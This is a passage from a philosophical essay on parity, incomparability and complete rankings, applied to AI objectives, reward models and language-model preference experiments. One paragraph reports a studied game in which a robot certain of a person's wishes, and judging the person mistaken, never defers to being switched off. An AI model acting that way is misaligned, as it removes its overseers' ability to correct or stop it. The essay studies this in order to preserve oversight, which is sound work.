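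The third conclusion is that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. If options are never unranked and exact ties are extremely rare, one option is almost always best, and people ought to do what is best. Someone choosing between music and law therefore almost always ought to choose a particular one, even if they can't find out which. Dorr and colleagues soften this conclusion by distinguishing "ought" from "must". A person may be permitted to take the slightly worse career even though they ought to take the better one.

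Dorr and colleagues recognise that readers may treat these conclusions as reasons to reject the principle. The vagueness reply makes the claim about confidence easier to accept, because nobody has to identify the exact number. It helps less with preference, because it is hard to believe that someone who has never managed to form a view about two careers must already like one at least as much as the other.

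### Arguments from choice

Other arguments for completeness concern what happens when people act on a ranking with gaps. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) uses two principles about risk. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Under Personal Good, a gamble is better if it gives everybody a better prospect.

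An example shows how they conflict. Suppose a poet's life and a surgeon's life are on a par, and would still be on a par if either were slightly better. Under the plain gamble, Ann and Bob both live as poets if a coin lands heads and as surgeons if it lands tails. Under the improved gamble, one gets a slightly better poet's life and the other a slightly better surgeon's life, and the coin decides who gets which. Each has a better prospect under the improved gamble, so Personal Good implies that it is better.

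But if Ann has the improved poet's life and Bob the improved surgeon's life, the outcome is slightly better for Ann than if both were ordinary poets, and on a par for Bob. Ann's slight gain doesn't seem to make the whole outcome better. The other comparisons work out the same way, so no outcome of the improved gamble is better than any outcome of the plain one. By Negative Dominance, the improved gamble is not better.

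This problem arises whether the lives are incomparable or on a par, since the ranking has a gap in both cases. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* suggests that people who accept such gaps should probably reject Negative Dominance. This is especially natural for those who think a gap is an indeterminacy between several complete rankings, because each of those rankings can favour the improved gamble. But they must then give up a view that several of them hold, that nobody has to prefer one gamble to another if they know they would have no preference between the results, however things turn out.

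In 1997 Chang described a simpler problem, which she called the merit pump. She directed it at philosophers who think that people can justifiably choose between incomparable options. Someone trades a cup of hot, freshly brewed tea for a cup of coffee that is incomparable with it in taste. They then trade the coffee for a cup of lukewarm tea, which is also incomparable with the coffee. If those philosophers are right, each trade was justified, but the person has ended up with worse tea than they started with. Chang warns that a person who kept choosing like this would be left with a life "barely worth living".

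A complete ranking prevents this. If the coffee is at least as good as the hot tea, it is better than the lukewarm tea, so nobody could justify the last trade.

Parity faces the same problem. If the coffee is on a par with both cups of tea, and people may choose either of two options on a par, they may make the same two trades. In 1997 Chang asked her opponents for a principled account of why such a series of choices is contrary to practical reason, but she needs one as much as they do. She later accepted the result instead, holding that a rational person may change careers twice and end up with a worse one than they started with. Raz could accept it too, so the merit pump gives no reason to prefer parity to incomparability.

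In another reply, which draws on her later work, Chang argues that someone who faces options on a par can commit to one of them and so create a new reason in its favour. A person who has committed to the coffee then has a reason to refuse the lukewarm tea. But this doesn't protect someone who trades without committing to anything.

People could also avoid the merit pump by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. Someone who remembers giving up the hot tea would then keep the coffee. The merit pump therefore supports completeness only if it is unreasonable to let earlier choices matter in this way. Even if people ought to choose as though their ranking were complete, it wouldn't follow that one drink tastes at least as good to them as the other.

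## What follows for the objectives of AI systems

A scalar objective gives every outcome a single number, and a system with such an objective aims for the highest number it can reach. Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, so a scalar objective ranks all outcomes and cannot represent two of them as on a par or incomparable.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang gives the example of a self-driving car whose software adds up weighted costs for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

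Someone might use chains to defend a ranking like this as more than a convenience. If small steps can link any two outcomes, it may seem to follow that a single scale ranks them all. But this runs together three claims:

- Any two outcomes can be compared.
- One complete ranking of the outcomes is correct.
- A system needs a complete ranking in order to act.

The chaining argument supports the claim that outcomes can be compared. It doesn't show that one complete ranking is correct, because that conclusion also requires the Trichotomy Thesis, which Chang rejects. Whether an AI system needs a complete ranking to act is a question about design. Someone could think that a system needs one and that every complete ranking misrepresents how some outcomes compare.

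### How reward models build chains

Developers often learn an objective from people's choices instead of setting the weights by hand. They show people pairs of answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), this kind of training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that gives each item a score. If A scores a and B scores b, the probability that people choose A over B is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so the odds in favour of A are eᵃ⁻ᵇ.

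Suppose people choose A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at the same odds. Then A's score is higher than B's by about 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, and B's is higher than C's by the same amount. A's score is therefore about 2.20 higher than C's, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Slight preferences add up in the same way. If each item in a chain of 26 beats the next at odds of only 1.1 to 1, or about 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first will beat the last at nearly 11 to 1. Chang's small-step principle carries only comparability along the chain, whereas the model also carries which item is better and by how much.

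Suppose Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par. People split evenly between them, but choose Mozart+ over Mozart nine times in ten. If nobody compares Mozart+ with Michelangelo, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose Mozart+ over Michelangelo nine times in ten. But according to the small-improvement argument, Mozart+ can be better than Mozart without being better than Michelangelo.

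Now suppose people do compare Mozart+ with Michelangelo, and split evenly again. No set of scores fits all three results. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores imply that Mozart+ beats Michelangelo 64% of the time, Michelangelo beats Mozart 64% of the time, and Mozart+ beats Mozart 76% of the time. The fitted model puts Michelangelo strictly between the other two, although people split evenly when comparing him with either one.

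Assigning each item one score produces a complete ranking even when the choices used to set the scores are inconsistent. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the people who made the choices had complete preferences, or that their values allow a complete ranking. Only how well the scores fit the choices could count for or against the assumption that each item has one score.

### What a near-even record leaves open

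Suppose people choose A over B 51 times in 100. The options may be equally good, so that people pick at random. One may be better, and people may often misjudge which. Or the two may be on a par. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B nearly equal scores in all three cases.

In the small-improvement test, if people still split evenly between B and a slightly improved A, the original options are probably not tied. But people who don't know which option is better would also split evenly, as Regan's objection implies. Wang concludes that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurability, which for Wang includes parity, from equality or uncertainty. Entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options, can't distinguish them either, because uncertainty and near-equality also produce an even spread.

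Forced choices make a person's preferences harder to learn. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, imagine a rational person who judges options by two utility functions that sometimes disagree. When forced to choose, the person weighs the two functions slightly differently each time, so their choice between the same two options may change from day to day. A machine that learns from these choices treats the changes as mistakes.

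Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot can act, do nothing or defer to a person, who can switch it off. If the robot is certain what the person wants but thinks the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best option. If the person is allowed to report that two options are incomparable, a rational person no longer looks mistaken, and no other action is clearly better than deferring. The first result depends on the robot's certainty, so forcing people to choose need not end human oversight if the robot remains unsure what they want.

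An AI system could also count too many pairs as incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues treat two options as incomparable whenever the person's utility functions rank them differently. If each function represents a single merit, their approach has the same fault as the Pareto rule, which leaves even the archivist's and the call-centre agent's careers unranked.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two reasons why people can't decide. They may be conflicted because strong priorities pull in opposite directions, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley spares their mother or a thousand strangers, or they may be indifferent, as when choosing whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which this difference has no effect on behaviour and indecision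 is only noise. In their simulations, a learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision, even without saying which kind.

Reports of conflict could help separate ties from the other cases, but a person who feels torn may simply not know which option is better. Wang doubts that most people could reliably report incommensurability, since telling it apart from uncertainty takes careful conceptual work. Relying on a few trained experts would make the data unrepresentative.

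### Experiments on language models

Nobody seems to have given language models the small-improvement test, though several recent experiments come close. Wang says no study has shown that language models can identify options as incommensurable.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair from lists of 50 items, varying the wording and the order of the options. They tested a condition that the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives imply. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The invented results for Mozart+ violate this condition, because Mozart+ should beat Michelangelo at least 90% of the time but does so only 50% of the time. The test can therefore detect the pattern in the small-improvement argument, although Chawla and colleagues did not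 design their items to be slight improvements on one another.

Nearly every combination of model and task failed the test by more than chance would explain. In one set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

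This resembles the model with several acceptable weightings of music and sculpture, but it is weak evidence for parity, because a language model's answers can mix several rankings for reasons that have nothing to do with value. The experiment also asked which of two American cities has more people. Only one ranking of cities by population is correct, yet the best mixture for OLMo 3 7B's answers used the equivalent of nearly five. One ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's answers about the runaway car, but that doesn't show that one ranking of those outcomes is correct.

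In *Mind the Gap* (2026), researchers let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. When asked for stated preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The researchers excluded the neutral answers because they needed decisive ones to build rankings. Neither answer amounts to a report of parity, but asking again with one option slightly improved would show which "Equal Preference" answers behave like ties.

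*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that larger language models have more complete and more transitive preferences, and so fits one utility scale to them. This result also favours a single scale, but one scale can fit most choices well if most pairs are easy to compare, and the dispute is about the hard pairs.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds large inconsistencies in language models' judgements about items when the items' prices change. It also warns that even a perfectly consistent model may assign values that people don't share.

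### Should machines recognise hard choices?

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that parity limits what AI can decide. Machine learning needs an objective function, which compresses the good and bad aspects of a result into one number and so cannot represent parity. Goodman therefore rejects computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of one reward signal. He also doubts Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn people's values from their choices. If people create some of their reasons by committing to an option, as Chang believes, then before they choose they may have no settled preference for a machine to discover.

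Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends candidates for a job. Designers could require that men and women have the same chance of a recommendation, or that men and women with similar characteristics get similar results. Researchers have proved that several attractive conditions of fairness can't in general all be met at once. Goodman infers that some conceptions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. But the proof shows only that the conditions conflict. One conception could still be better than the others, or it could be vague which is best. To establish parity, Goodman would have to show that none of these conceptions is better than or equal to another, and that they are still comparable.

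In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines that recognise hard choices. Wang quotes her as saying that a machine facing one should "halt its processing and await human input". Chang thinks that if options are incomparable, or if it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, how they relate does not rule out tossing a coin, but that if they are on a par, their being on a par never makes a coin toss permissible.

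On Chang's view, the chaining argument could affect how people should design AI systems. If hard pairs are incomparable, a machine may choose between them at random. If the chaining argument shows that they are comparable, and the small-improvement argument rules out the standard relations (better, worse and equal), the options are on a par and the machine should consult a person. Someone who thinks that people may also pick arbitrarily between options on a par would see less reason to treat the two cases differently. Wang, for example, thinks a coin toss is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal.

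In the 2026 Cherwell interview, the interviewer suggested that a machine without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compared such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but a child who always follows them gives up some agency. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang also said in a 2025 talk that a machine might predict which option a person would commit to, but that the prediction can't replace the commitment. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose someone's career. It applies less clearly to a car's path through traffic, which isn't a choice about what sort of person anyone will become.

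Wang agrees that optimisers can't identify hard choices, but gives a different argument. A system with a scalar objective always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equal. A system could instead use Pareto optimisation, which keeps every option that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. But if preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake score highest on different objectives, this method would keep both, although the choice between them is easy. It also keeps equally good options, so it can't distinguish them from hard cases either.

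Wang also criticises Goodman and Chang for not discussing advanced language models, whose output can describe a choice as hard and explain why. Goodman, however, wrote before ChatGPT existed. Wang thinks they don't explain why machines must recognise hard choices, given that people have long relied on ordinary software that doesn't. A car that stopped to consult its driver at every hard choice would also be dangerous. Wang objects too that Chang defines hard choices by what an agent's reasons support, while no current AI system responds to reasons. Chang could answer that designers can respond to reasons on a machine's behalf, by deciding which choices it should hand over to people.

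### The case for scalar objectives

A defender of scalar objectives could hold that a complete ranking of outcomes exists. If Dorr and colleagues are right about comparative words, then for any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other, and the difficulty is finding out which. But a scalar objective can be useful even if no complete ranking is correct.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies that a utility function can capture human values completely, but argues that keeping several objectives only postpones the problem, because the system must still select one policy when it acts. That selection requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. A scalar objective at least makes its weighting explicit, and it avoids the merit pump as long as the weights stay fixed.

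Wang describes a study of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives sicker patients better access to them, but it also increases transport time and cost. One possible rule scores each patient by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules, discarded any that did worse than another rule on some measures and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. People can then make the hard choice once, when they choose the rule, and software can use it to produce a complete ranking of patients whenever a liver becomes available. Patients and doctors can see the penalty for distance and argue about its size.

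This gives a good reason to use a complete ranking, but not to think it is the correct one. It also doesn't show that every system needs one, since a system can act without ranking every option. It could choose any option that no available alternative beats, or hand the choice to a person.

A system can also look for a better option. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) discusses an agent that values both compassion and honesty but doesn't know how to trade one against the other. The agent can describe its options in more detail, for instance by distinguishing between telling a friend a painful truth bluntly and telling it gently. The gentle way might be kinder than every other option and no less honest, so the agent could choose it without weighing honesty against compassion. This won't help when every version of each option sacrifices some compassion or honesty.

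Wang also sketches a system with several reward models, each with slightly different weights, that prefers one option to another only when every model scores it higher. When the models rank two options differently, the system treats the choice as hard. Slightly improving one option usually won't make the rankings match, so the system passes the small-improvement test. The sketch shows that parity limits AI less than Goodman suggests, since a machine can use several numbers instead of one.

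But disagreement among the reward models doesn't show that two options are on a par. The models may disagree because developers trained them on too little data, which would make the choice uncertain rather than hard in Chang's sense. The system also can't represent options that are truly incomparable, as Rabinowicz pointed out about Chang's similar model. To treat disagreement as parity, designers would need independent reasons to think each set of weights is acceptable and the options are comparable. People's choices between pairs can't supply those reasons.
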